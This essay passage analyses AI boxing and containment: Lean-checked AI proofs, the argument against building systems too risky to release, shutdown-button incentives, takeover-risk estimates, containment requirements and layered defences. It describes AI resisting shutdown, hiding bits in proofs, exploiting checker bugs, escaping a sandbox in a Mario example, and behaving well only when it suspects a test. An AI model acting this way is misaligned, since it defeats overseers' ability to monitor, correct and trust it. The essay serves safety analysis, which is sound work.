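Mathematical answers are the clearest case of answers that people can check, and AI systems supplied a great many of them in 2026. Much of the checking uses Lean, a language in which people or AI systems can write a proof for a computer to verify. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of this kind is checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

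The third gift in Feynman's story was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on November 20 by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had found it with the company's Claude AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a written version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop."

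A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof. They had checked four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement in that library the year before, so Claude didn't get to choose what counted as success.
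2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same proof file.
3. The theorem it proves is the right one. Two independent tools compared it with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last check matters most for boxing, because a checker is itself a program and an AI might find a flaw in it. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes the problem in *Riemann con leche* (2026). In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people found several in Lean's checker and in others. Some users began to worry that an AI told to prove a theorem would exploit a bug instead. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked to, but he built a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. The Lean community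 used it on the Riemann proof.

The files could also have harmed the computer they were checked on. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had earlier examined 13 million lines of Lean from Anthropic that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, put them in a sandbox first. He explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that AI-written code could in theory delete all your files. The final checks of the Riemann proof ran on an inert copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original. So even an answer that can be fully checked may need to be confined until someone has checked it.

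Buzzard also warns against reading too much into "checked in Lean". In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, fewer than half of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. Three of the papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a machine check would catch.

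Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT, also from October, needs similar care. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of simple conditions. Anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the list, but Anthropic claimed that its method always finds the answer faster than experts had thought possible. Establishing that takes a proof, because no number of trial runs can show it. OpenAI separately refuted the same conjecture about 3-SAT with a machine-checked proof in Lean. That proof settles the conjecture but doesn't certify Anthropic's algorithm.

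None of these systems was boxed in the strict sense. The model that found the core of Anthropic's algorithm was merely unreleased. Alpöge credits "Claude", a name that covers both released and unreleased models. In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that they worked together for months, that he guided them both to a promising case, and that Claude's suggestions then began to leave him "in awe", which would alarm a gatekeeper. The proof is good evidence that people can verify an AI's work without understanding it, but it doesn't show that they could have obtained the proof from a boxed AI.

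The keepers of a boxed AI can sometimes use part of its answer without letting the rest out. Suppose they write the statement of a theorem and give it to the AI. The AI writes a proof, a separate machine inside the box checks it, and a green light comes on if the proof is valid. The proof may contain hundreds of millions of bits, but only one leaves the box. The AI can only choose whether the light comes on, and it can't turn it on for a false statement unless the checking machine has a flaw. This avoids the conflict between confining the AI and using its answers, at least for questions of this kind.

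For the Riemann hypothesis, though, mathematicians would have learned very little from the light. They had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and they want new ideas from the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres (2026) cites in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, expects it to take years to extract them. People have to read the proof to do that, which again gives the AI a way to pass them hidden information. A theorem can have many valid proofs, and an AI that chose freely between two equally good steps a thousand times could hide a thousand bits of information in a proof that passed every check.

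The green light would be worth more for things people had designed themselves. Engineers could ask whether their design for a chip or an aircraft controller meets its specification, and a single trustworthy yes or no might save lives. This is a real use for a boxed superintelligence, but it is a small part of what its builders hope for, and it includes none of Feynman's other four gifts.

Training may somewhat widen the range of useful answers that keepers can check, since developers can most easily train an AI on tasks they can score. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams is less sure that the skill extends far beyond mathematics and programming. If Yudkowsky is right, a boxed AI would be best at tasks whose results its keepers can most easily check. But Yudkowsky points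 out that people can also test whether a change makes AI better. The keepers could confirm that a boxed system's new training method produces a more capable model, but they would then have a second AI whose goals they couldn't check.

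## The argument that a system too risky to release should not be built

Some people argue that a builder who isn't confident enough to release an AI system should not build it, however good the box may be. They think the mistake is creating an AI whose goals its keepers can't check, which is an earlier and larger decision than boxing it.

People can accept this argument while believing that most boxes would hold. It is also narrower than opposition to advanced AI in general, since it rules out only systems that their builders wouldn't trust outside a box.

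### The dispute over WebGPT

Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI before founding the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, made this argument bluntly in 2022, in the comments on Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. The commenters were discussing WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to answer questions by searching the web and following links. One critic described it as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet", meaning that the model learned by trial and reward while connected to the outside world. The critic didn't think GPT-3 was capable enough to be dangerous online, but expected other developers to copy the method with stronger models and wanted OpenAI to set an example by boxing its own models.

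The critic also said that many plans for AI safety already amounted to boxing unaligned AIs and getting them to help with alignment research. Christiano denied that this was the main plan and thought it would be a bad one. He wrote that builders should aim for an AI that would not stab them even if it had a knife and their backs were turned, and that "if you can't do that then you should not build the AI."

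In this comparison, the knife stands for access, such as an internet connection, and the turned back stands for a lapse in monitoring. Boxing means denying the AI that access and trying to monitor it without a lapse. Christiano asks what the AI would do if both precautions failed at once.

He did not recommend handing over the knife. He agreed that builders want defence in depth and so should not arm an AI while looking away. His objection was to the price. Web access seemed to him a feeble weapon compared with the opportunities an AI needs in order to be useful, and he didn't want builders to give up more important protections to remove it. He thought some kinds of boxing made more sense than cutting off the web, particularly careful choices about how training is set up, and he rated better security above both. He expected even these to matter less than how intelligent the model was and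 whether it was deceiving its builders. (He also doubted that a habit of boxing would make builders more careful.)

The two sides disagreed about what safety researchers were planning. The critic remembered Carl Shulman, another researcher, saying in conversations that he hoped to make AIs compete with each other, box them, deny them lasting memories and use them for alignment work. The critic also quoted a recent OpenAI post saying that AIs doing alignment research would not need unrestricted internet access. A third commenter thought the developers planned to box a system during training to help it turn out aligned, then give it access afterwards.

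That reading is compatible with the do-not-build argument. A builder can keep a half-trained model offline because it is not yet ready to be trusted, while fully expecting to trust the finished system. The argument applies to a builder who expects the finished system to be hostile and plans to use it anyway.

### The non-adversarial principle

The idea that a box should never be the plan is older than this exchange. Arbital, an online encyclopedia whose articles on AI alignment Yudkowsky largely wrote, made it a design rule in its *Non-adversarial principle*, which states that human operators and an advanced AI should, by design, never come into conflict. If an AI has an off-switch, its designers should start by asking how to make an AI that wants the switch to exist, rather than how to guard the switch from it. If they don't think the AI is ready for the internet, they should first try to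 make one that would do no harm there even if it got access.

The argument treats AI as search. To carry out a task, even one as small as putting a strawberry on a plate, an AI searches for a plan that would work. If getting online would help with its goals, it will also search for ways to get online. Keepers who rely on an air gap are then hoping that it finds none, which requires them to have anticipated every way out the AI could think of. People who think no box can hold a superintelligence expect it to find one the keepers missed. Arbital argues that the builders should never have created an AI that runs this search. Even if the search fails, they have used computing power on a process that works against them. The article compares this to building a toaster and then adding a small refrigerator to cool the toast.

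This argument does not rule out boxing an AI. Arbital says it would be wise to air-gap any AI under development, however safe its design seemed, and compares the air gap to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts, but no operator would deliberately cause a meltdown on the grounds that the shell will hold. Likewise, AI designers should build the air gap but design the AI as if the gap were going to disappear. If the AI does try to escape, they should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed.

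Two laboratories could therefore have identical boxes and only one be breaking the rule, depending on how each would respond to an escape attempt that its box stopped. A laboratory that would patch the box and restart the same model is breaking the rule, because it is treating the box as part of the plan. The box is a fallback if the laboratory would shut the model down and treat the attempt as proof that its training method had failed.

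The reactor comparison gives the principle less support than it seems to. Even after a shutdown, the fuel in most reactors would overheat without cooling, so operators must constantly control a danger in the thing they have built. Nuclear engineers avoid relying on the last barrier, but they do rely on pumps, valves and backup generators, and most people would not call a reactor a design failure because it needs them. But a core doesn't search for weak points in its shell, and engineers can calculate the pressure the shell has to withstand. Nobody can make a similar calculation for an AI that is trying to get out, which is a better reason to avoid having to contain such an AI than the reactor comparison.

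An earlier version of the principle appeared in June 2001, the same month the SL4 mailing list argued about an AI jail. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," using "Friendly" for an AI whose actions benefit people. He complained that designers were piling up safeguards against things that could happen only long after the AI had started to go wrong.

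Yudkowsky still supported safeguards. He thought a Friendly AI should agree that it needed them, because a programming error or a stray particle of radiation that altered its memory might make it unfriendly by its own standards. A more intelligent AI would be harder to contain if it wanted to leave, but if it wanted the box to work, it could strengthen the box by reporting holes in it.

Arbital proposes an "omnipotence test", a thought experiment that asks whether the outcome would be disastrous if the AI suddenly knew everything and could do anything. If so, only its limited knowledge and power protect people from it. This test is much harder to pass than Christiano's knife test. Most people can be trusted with a kitchen knife behind someone's back, but few would be safe with unlimited power, because small faults in their values would then have enormous effects. A builder who required every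 system to pass the omnipotence test would build almost nothing. The knife test is more reasonable for a system of limited ability, though it becomes stricter as the system's ability grows, because a more capable AI can do more with any opportunity it gets.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how to follow the principle, as Arbital admits in working through the case of an AI that fetches coffee and has a shutdown button:

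1. An AI can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so by default it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button.
2. Suppose the designers make it want the button to exist. It still wants nobody to press it.
3. Suppose they make it want people to press the button whenever they wish to. It now has a reason to influence what they wish.
4. Suppose they make it want to shut down once someone presses the button. It may first build a second agent to fetch the coffee.
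5. Suppose they try to stop it from thinking about the button at all. Any accurate picture of its surroundings includes a button, so a system that is good at understanding the world will tend to rediscover it.

Each repair moves the conflict somewhere else, and Arbital calls implementing the principle a major open problem. If nobody can yet build a very capable AI that accepts correction, then a rule against building one that doesn't would require developers to stop building very capable AI. Supporters of the argument can accept that conclusion, but it is much more demanding than "design your AI to be cooperative".

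Arbital also argues that everything an AI does is its designers' choice, so they have no excuse for running a computation that is trying to hurt them. This fits a hand-written program better than a trained model. Developers choose the training tasks and the scoring, and find out only afterwards, if at all, what goals the model has learned. They may be running a model that is searching for a way out without having intended it or knowing about it, in which case they haven't knowingly built an enemy. Christiano's wording still applies, because he asks whether developers are able to build an AI that would leave them unharmed, and developers who can't tell what goals their model has can hardly be confident that they have built one.

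### Risk before release

A second reason not to build a dangerous system is that keeping it inside the company doesn't remove most of the danger, which begins when the system exists. Christiano also made this point in 2022. He thought that any AI smart enough to be dangerous with internet access could very probably do harm without it, so boxing would at best create an unstable situation in which one leak from the laboratory would be catastrophic.

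Christiano has since given it much more weight. In September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He noted that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, and said recent incidents suggested that this could lead agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers built it without better alignment methods, and he made no exception for unreleased systems.

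His public warnings became sharper in November. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his Toronto lectures, in which he called an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A week later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. His September figure of 15% over three years was an overall estimate that included the chance that the industry would slow down, whereas the coin flip assumed that it wouldn't, so the two figures don't show that his estimate rose from 15% to 50% in two months.

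Christiano's clearest statement about systems that a company builds but holds back is in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He said that if developers produced very powerful AI and delayed deploying it for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system would leak or that someone would steal it or the techniques behind it. The thieves would have no reason to keep it boxed, so a company with perfect gatekeepers and a flawless sandbox could still be the source of an uncontained superintelligence.

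According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. They reached the Slack messaging system or OpenAI's shared code, and had enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. He concluded that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them. He expected the security work to take at least some months, perhaps six to twelve, and admitted that few people shared his view.

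These intrusions are good evidence that research methods are easy to steal, but weaker evidence that finished models are. Hundreds of engineers have to read and change the shared code, while only some staff and programs need to copy a model's weights, the very large files of numbers that make it up. A company might therefore guard the weights well and the code badly. Stolen methods would still help a rival build a similar system, but the rival would need the computers to train it.

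Christiano's advice has therefore moved to an earlier stage of development. In 2022 he said that people should not build an AI they couldn't trust. In 2026 he said that they should stop developing better methods for building AI while thieves could steal those methods, even if no model had yet gone wrong. Both recommendations follow from the view that people should avoid making something dangerous rather than rely on withholding it.

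A reader who commented on Christiano's statement made the same point about OpenAI's safeguards, arguing that most of the extinction risk comes from training and internal runs and very little from release. Others had been discussing whether the board's Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano was joining, could delay a model's release. The OpenAI Foundation describes a wider role for the committee, covering safety and security practices across the company. If the reader is right, that wider role matters more than a veto over releases, for the same reason METR gave against relying on tests before release.

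The two reasons given so far call for different remedies. Better security would address the worry about theft, and Christiano asks for a pause only until developers have it. But it would not change a hostile AI's motives. A company that had solved its security problems could still be running a system that was trying to escape, and Arbital's argument for stopping would still apply.

Christiano's position in 2026 also contains a tension. As Patel summarises it, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves while rapidly improving one another. This resembles the plan his critic described in 2022, in which people rely on AIs they don't fully trust to make later ones trustworthy. Christiano could reply that the systems doing the early work will be weak enough, or well enough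 aligned, to pass the knife test. That might be true of the first few generations, but it becomes harder to establish as the work speeds up.

### Less intelligence and more access

Christiano also argued in 2022 that building a highly intelligent AI and boxing it is usually a bad tradeoff, and that "we really want dumber models doing more useful things". An AI's usefulness depends on its intelligence and on its access to information and tools, and he thought nearly all the danger came from the intelligence. If so, developers who want a given amount of useful work should get it from a less intelligent model with more access.

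Suppose a company wants to fix bugs in its software. It could use an extremely capable boxed model that sees only the code engineers paste in and can't run anything. Or it could use a weaker model that reads the whole program, looks up the documentation, and tests and revises its changes. The weaker model might fix just as many bugs, and its mistakes would be easier to recognise because it would be less able to hide them from people who understand the code. Christiano would say that taking away the weaker model's access and making up for it with more intelligence swaps a small risk for a large one.

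His critic replied that intelligence isn't a single quantity, and that a developer might prefer a savant, an AI that knows a lot about proteins and almost nothing about human psychology, computer security or its own situation. A box helps to produce one because it limits what the AI can learn as well as what it can do. This is a good reply for specialised systems, but it is less convincing for large language models, which learn a great deal about people from an enormous range of human writing before anyone decides what to withhold.

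The trade also fails when a weaker model can't do the job at all. No amount of web browsing would have enabled GPT-3 to prove the Riemann hypothesis. For problems like that, only a very capable system would help, and developers may need just a short answer or one that a machine can check. Boxing limits a system's usefulness least in these cases. Christiano's trade looks best for ordinary work, such as office tasks and programming, where access helps much more than a bit of extra intelligence.

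He may also have been too relaxed about access. In 2022 he guessed that WebGPT was responsible for less than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities, which seems reasonable for a model that could only search and click. But the agents that breached another company's systems in 2026 were not superintelligent, and the breach was possible partly because they could reach those systems. He would probably answer that people recover from failures of this size and learn from them. He said in 2022 that seeing a web-browsing model game its training would reduce risk overall, because the lesson would be valuable and the direct harm close to zero. That defence gets weaker as the direct harm grows.

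### When a box beats both alternatives

Neither Christiano nor Arbital gives a way to calculate when boxing is better than not building. The simplified model below, including its numbers, was invented to test the argument.

Suppose a developer can release a system, use it only inside a box, or not build it. Let R be the benefit of releasing it and B the smaller benefit of using it in a box. Let p be the chance that the system would cause a loss L if it were free, and e the chance that the box fails against a system of that kind. The three choices are then worth:

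- R − pL for release
- B − peL for boxing
- 0 for not building

The expected loss from release, pL, measures how risky the system is. Three steps show when boxing is the best choice.

1. Boxing beats not building if B − peL is greater than 0, which means that pL is less than B/e.
2. Boxing beats release if B − peL is greater than R − pL, which means that pL is greater than (R − B)/(1 − e).
3. A system can meet both conditions only if (R − B)/(1 − e) is less than B/e. Multiplying out gives eR − eB < B − eB, and so e < B/R.

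Boxing is therefore the best choice at some level of risk only if the chance that the box fails against a system that would do harm is smaller than the fraction of the system's benefit that remains when it is boxed. If boxed use gives a fifth of the benefit, the box must fail against such a system less than a fifth of the time.

If R = 100, B = 20 and e = 0.05, boxing is best when pL is between about 84 and 400. Below that range, releasing the system is best, and above it, not building it is best. If e is 0.5 instead, boxing is never best. The table gives the value of each choice at four levels of risk.

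| Expected loss if released (pL) | Release | Box with e = 0.05 | Box with e = 0.5 | Do not build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 17.5 | −5 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 15.5 | −25 | 0 |
| 200 | −100 | 10 | −80 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −900 | −30 | −480 | 0 |

The do-not-build argument is therefore wrong as a universal rule. A system with an expected loss of 200 is too risky to release, but a developer with the better box gains 10 by building it and keeping it boxed. The argument is right about the same system if the box fails half the time, and about the system in the last row with either box. Whether it holds in a real case depends on how likely the box is to fail and how useful the system is inside it.

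The case for boxing is weaker when the possible loss is very large. Suppose L is 10,000, a hundred times the benefit of release. With the better box, boxing makes sense when the expected loss is between 84 and 400, so p must be between 0.84% and 4%. If L is a million, p must be between about 0.008% and 0.04%. The worse the possible disaster, the safer the developer must already believe the system to be before boxing it makes sense. A developer who thinks there is an even chance of disaster should build only if the loss is less than eight times the benefit of release, which no one would say of human extinction. For the greatest dangers, the calculation roughly agrees with Arbital's advice to box a system only if you already expect it to be safe.

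Developers also have to estimate e, the chance that the box fails against a system that would do harm if it got out. A small chance of a serious hole can account for most of that estimate. Suppose a team estimates from tests that its box would fail 1% of the time, which would justify boxing systems with an expected loss of up to 2,000. But the team allows a 10% chance that it has missed a serious hole, in which case the box would fail 90% of the time. The average is then 9.9%, and the limit drops to about 200. Tests on well-behaved models can't rule out such a hole, because a system that would do harm may be the only kind that looks for it.

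Boxing also becomes less attractive the longer it lasts. If R and B build up at a steady rate, B stays at a fifth of R. But if a box has a 1% chance of failing each week, the chance that it has failed passes 20% in the 23rd week. A box may therefore be worth using for a month of experiments but not for a year of production.

Christiano's point about weaker models changes the alternative to boxing. A developer who decides against the dangerous system might instead release a weaker one, worth w after subtracting its risks. Boxing then has to beat w instead of 0, so the condition becomes e < (B − w)/(R − w). If w is 10, the box must fail less than about 11% of the time, and with e = 0.05 the upper limit on pL falls from 400 to 200. If w is 20 or more, boxing is never best, even if the box is perfect. This is the most effective version of the do-not-build argument for commercial systems, because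 it doesn't require anyone to show that boxes leak. It requires only a weaker model that can do most of the same work, which exists for many tasks.

The model leaves out two points in favor of boxing. Developers learn from testing a boxed system, which may be the only way to become confident about it, and if one developer refrains from building the system, another might build it anyway. The model also leaves out a point against boxing, the pressure to open the box once the system's answers become useful, which would raise e. Finally, it assumes that the same people bear the gains and losses. A company that collects R or B while the public bears most of L will find boxing, and release, more attractive than they are overall.

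### Building in small steps

The model assumes a single decision to build, but AI development rarely involves one. Developers save copies of a system many times while training it. They train it further on particular tasks, connect it to tools, and let a few employees try it, then more. The next system is often an enlarged version of the last. "Don't build it" is hard to apply here because there is nothing to test at the beginning, and once there is, the system already exists and someone could steal it.

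This is a fair objection to the slogan, but gradual development gives developers more decisions. They can decide whether to start a training run, whether to continue past the latest saved copy, and whether to put a model to work on its successor. At each point they could ask what would happen if the next version got out. If the steps are small, the current version offers some evidence about the next one. Developers could continue while the answer was acceptable and stop when it wasn't, without ever deciding whether to build a superintelligence.

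Small steps work less well if the kind of evidence changes along the way. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, expects such a change as models pass human intelligence, which *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* (2026) calls a "phase shift". Until then, people can mostly judge a model's work and correct its mistakes, but afterwards the feedback that trains each new model comes increasingly from earlier models. Irving thinks the companies' plans might work, but says there is no compelling evidence that they would still work after the change. A developer might take twenty small steps, each well supported by the one before, and then find that the evidence for the next step depends on the tested model's own claims.

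Evaluation awareness may mislead developers even before that. Christiano said in his Toronto lectures that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, good results on ten successive versions could all have the same flaw. Developers who build gradually would then have many chances to stop but no clear sign of when they should.

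### Confident enough for whom?

"Too risky to release" can also mean several things. A company might share a model with ten hospitals, sell it to the public, or publish the weights for anyone to alter. It might trust the model to mark homework but not to run a power station. A builder can be confident enough for one kind of release but not another, so anyone making the argument needs to specify which kind they mean.

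Part of the confusion comes from failing to separate what the AI might do from what its users might do. Suppose a company builds a model that is excellent at finding security flaws in software. The model is honest and does what its operators ask, but the company won't release it because some customers would use it to break into banks. Christiano's comparison is about the model's own behaviour, and this model wouldn't betray anyone. On that reading, the company has done nothing wrong by building it and lending it to people who repair software. A rule against building anything unfit for public release would forbid much useful work, just as a similar rule would close most laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

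A perfectly loyal AI can be as dangerous as a disloyal one if it is stolen, because it will then serve the thief. A company that keeps such a model for trusted users has to guard it as closely as a weapon. If it can't, Christiano's second reason for not building the model applies, even though his first does not.

The confidence required also depends on the stakes. In the model above, release beats not building when p is less than R/L. The risk must therefore be below 10% if the worst outcome is ten times as large as the benefit, and below one in a million if it is a million times as large. The same AI could be safe enough to release as a homework tutor but not as the controller of a power station.

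That works as long as an AI's job limits the harm it can do. When a tutor gives a wrong answer, a pupil loses some marks, whatever the reason for the mistake. But if a misaligned superintelligence working as a tutor could use its conversations with pupils to get money, copies of itself or human helpers, L would be about as large in the classroom as in the power station, and giving it a modest job would be another form of boxing.

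## The case for developing containment anyway

The do-not-build argument requires developers to be confident in a system before they create it. Supporters of containment reply that much of the confidence in complicated software comes from testing, which can't happen until the system exists. If developers don't know whether a system is dangerous, they need a place to run it where its mistakes will do little harm. A rule against building any system that needs containment would therefore block one of the main ways developers learn to build systems that are safe without it.

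*The AGI Containment Problem* made the case for developing containment in 2016. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy expected the first human-level AI to be a buggy experiment that might surprise even its makers. Their example is an AI trained to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*.

1. The AI explores the game and finds bugs, which to the AI are simply part of how its world works.
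2. It uses one of them to run its own code on the games console, as human players have done, and sets its score to the largest number that fits, about 2.1 billion.
3. The software that reports the score to the AI has room for a larger number. The AI finds another bug, breaks out of the simulated console and starts running code on the server underneath.
4. Breaking out has now raised its score enormously twice. On the server it may discover the internet, and other copies of the game with low scores.

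Nobody gave this AI a wish to escape. Developers would want to know in advance whether a system will try to escape, but they have to run it to find out, which gives it the chance to try. The three authors write that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves."

Opponents of building such systems can answer that developers should gain confidence from weaker systems and from understanding the design. The 2016 paper also describes testing as only a complement to good design. But a system whose design looks sound can still behave unexpectedly, and a weaker system may lack the very abilities that would make its successor dangerous. The case for a test bench is therefore convincing when a system's safety is in doubt. It gives developers no reason to build a system they already expect to be hostile, and a test bench doesn't stop thieves from stealing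 a system during testing.

### What a container has to do

A container for testing has to keep the AI in and also keep the results trustworthy. Keeping it in means blocking every channel the developers didn't intend, including radio interference from the hardware and deleted files left on a disk. The 2016 paper adds five other requirements:

- Logs and debugging tools must show what the AI actually computed, whatever it would like them to show.
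- Automatic checks, or tripwires, must shut the AI down if it strays. The AI must be unable to remove them or study them in detail.
- Researchers must be able to repeat a test with the same inputs and get the same result.
- They must be able to restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, so the AI must never get the chance to rewrite the software built into the machine's components.
- Experiments that share hardware must be unable to signal to each other.

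No software met all six requirements in 2016, though Babcock and colleagues thought engineers could build a container that did, mostly from existing tools. But the following year, for their guidelines, they checked the main sandboxing and virtualization products and found that every one had had a critical security flaw in the previous two years. They saw no reason to think that any of these products would ever hold an AI smarter than a human.

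The two papers still favor using boxes. Earlier research had concentrated on boxes for a superintelligence, which are so restrictive that a company racing its competitors would refuse to adopt them. The papers divide containment into three kinds, according to the burden each places on developers.

| Kind | Cost to developers | Examples | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Similar to adopting a new software library | Firewalls, virtual machines, ordinary sandboxes | Teams that don't expect a breakthrough but might have one |
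| Medium | Noticeable, but not enough to put them out of the race | Stopping the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs, outside supervisors who practise with drills, special hardware | AI that may be near human level |
| Heavy | Severe loss of speed or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers, running the AI in encrypted form, a data centre in a very inaccessible place | Superintelligence |

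These priorities make sense because even a modest box gives more protection than an excellent one that nobody uses. Babcock and colleagues also warned that researchers might tolerate a frustrating container only up to a point, then disable something important to get their work done.

They saw containment as a temporary tool for developing AI that learns what humans value and helps its makers find and fix its faults. They thought developers were very unlikely to get such an AI right on the first try. Arbital's goal is the same kind of AI, and the disagreement is about whether developers may run untrustworthy ones while working toward it.

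A recent advance makes one part of a container much stronger. An AI agent acts through a layer of ordinary software, which turns the model's output into actions such as opening a file. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this layer lets through only permitted actions. The proof assumes the AI may attempt any action, so the guarantee holds regardless of the AI's intelligence or goals. It even covers tricks that no human has thought of, as long as they have to pass through this layer.

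The demonstration used a minimal system that had four kinds of action and could read files only in one folder, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. The proof assumes that the AI can affect the world only through the layer, so it does not cover flaws in the operating system or hardware. It also does not cover persuasion, because a permitted message can still mislead its reader. If one of the approved tools is a general command line, the guarantee is worth very little. The method also depends on writing the right safety conditions. Moon and Varshney had AI models write them, and in one experiment a model left part of a condition empty, which made it trivially true, but it still passed all three of their automatic quality checks.

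### What a passed test is worth

Suppose developers test 1,000 new systems, 200 of which are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, so it flags 160 dangerous systems and 40 safe ones. Of the 800 that pass, 40 are dangerous, so the chance that a system is dangerous falls from 20% before the test to 5% once it passes.

If the test catches only 30% of the dangerous systems, 900 systems pass and 140 of them are dangerous. A system that passes then has about a 16% chance of being dangerous, which is not much lower than before the test.

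The difference can decide whether building the system makes sense. Suppose releasing any system brings a benefit of 100, and releasing a dangerous one also causes a loss of 1,000. Releasing an untested system is worth 100 − 200 = −100 on average, so a developer with no test should not build it for release. With the better test, a system that passes is worth 100 − 50 = 50. Since 80% of systems pass, building and testing one is worth 40 on average. Even if a dangerous system had a 1% chance of escaping during the test, that would lower the average by only about 2. With the weaker test, a system that passes is worth 100 − 156 = −56, so the developer still shouldn't release it.

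So a developer can be right to build a system it rightly distrusts, provided the test is good and containment holds until the test ends. If the test is poor, the argument against building the system is correct.

Developers seldom know how reliably their tests detect a dangerous model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a preview of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in simulated scenarios as a research assistant inside an AI company, to see whether it would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes the results as initial evidence that it would not. It also warns that the tests might have missed a model inclined to sabotage, because such a model might act only when highly confident of not getting caught, or wait for some other trigger. The tests' detection rate is therefore unknown, and it is harder to estimate when a model can tell that it is being tested.

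Further tests may not help. A second test like the better one would reduce the chance of danger from 5% to about 1% if it caught dangerous systems independently of the first. But if the 40 dangerous systems that passed the first test did so because they can recognise any test, they would also pass the second, and the chance would stay at about 5%. A result also holds only for the conditions of the test, so Singh and colleagues want developers to report it with the sandbox's boundary and the assumptions behind it.

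John Wentworth, who supervised *How Do We Align an AGI*, made a broader objection in the comments on it. He wrote that once a box holds a capable, unfriendly AI, it might raise humanity's chance of survival only "from epsilon to 2*epsilon", doubling a chance that was almost zero. He was happy to use a box if it took little effort. But he thought that if developers can't see a problem in a system's behaviour, they won't fix it by trying again, however safely.

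Another commenter compared the box to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers fail repeatedly without serious consequences, though it doesn't solve any of the problems of flight by itself. A third replied that an aircraft that fails in a wind tunnel doesn't then get out and crash. This criticism is fair, though it would matter less for a system too weak to break out.

Wentworth's estimate is for an AI already known to be unfriendly, while the developers in the example think there is an 80% chance that theirs is safe. This difference explains much of the apparent disagreement. His point about detection applies to both cases, however. Better containment makes it safer to run a test that catches 30% of dangerous systems, but it doesn't raise that percentage.

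### Layers and the flaws they share

A box can also back up other precautions. Turchin bases a four-level scheme on nuclear power plants:

1. **Safe design.** Most reactors use fuel too weak for a nuclear explosion. The equivalent is an AI with safe goals and no drive to improve itself.
2. **Monitoring and shutdown.** Emergency rods stop the reaction if it starts to run away. Automatic circuit breakers would stop an AI that began to improve itself or turned against its owners.
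3. **Barriers.** The box corresponds to the concrete shell around a reactor.
4. **Measures outside.** Around a plant, these are an exclusion zone and iodine tablets. Against an AI that has escaped, Turchin suggests cutting off the internet or planting data that would halt the AI if it read them.

Turchin expects the inner levels to provide most of the protection, and gives the box roughly a 10% chance of stopping a hostile AI. But the scheme includes about 30 separate measures, and weak measures can be effective in combination. If each fails 90% of the time, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so together they would stop the AI about 96% of the time.

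Turchin doesn't believe containment would work against a superintelligence. He guesses that people could safely use an AI about as capable as ten people working together, but that one as capable as more than a thousand would break most of the defences.

The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If three layers each fail 10% of the time, all three will then fail only once in 1,000. But if there is also a 5% chance of a single flaw that defeats all three, the chance of total failure is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5%, which is about fifty times as high. Adding a fourth layer with the same flaw would hardly change this. Reducing the chance of the shared flaw from 5% to 1% would cut the total to about 1%.

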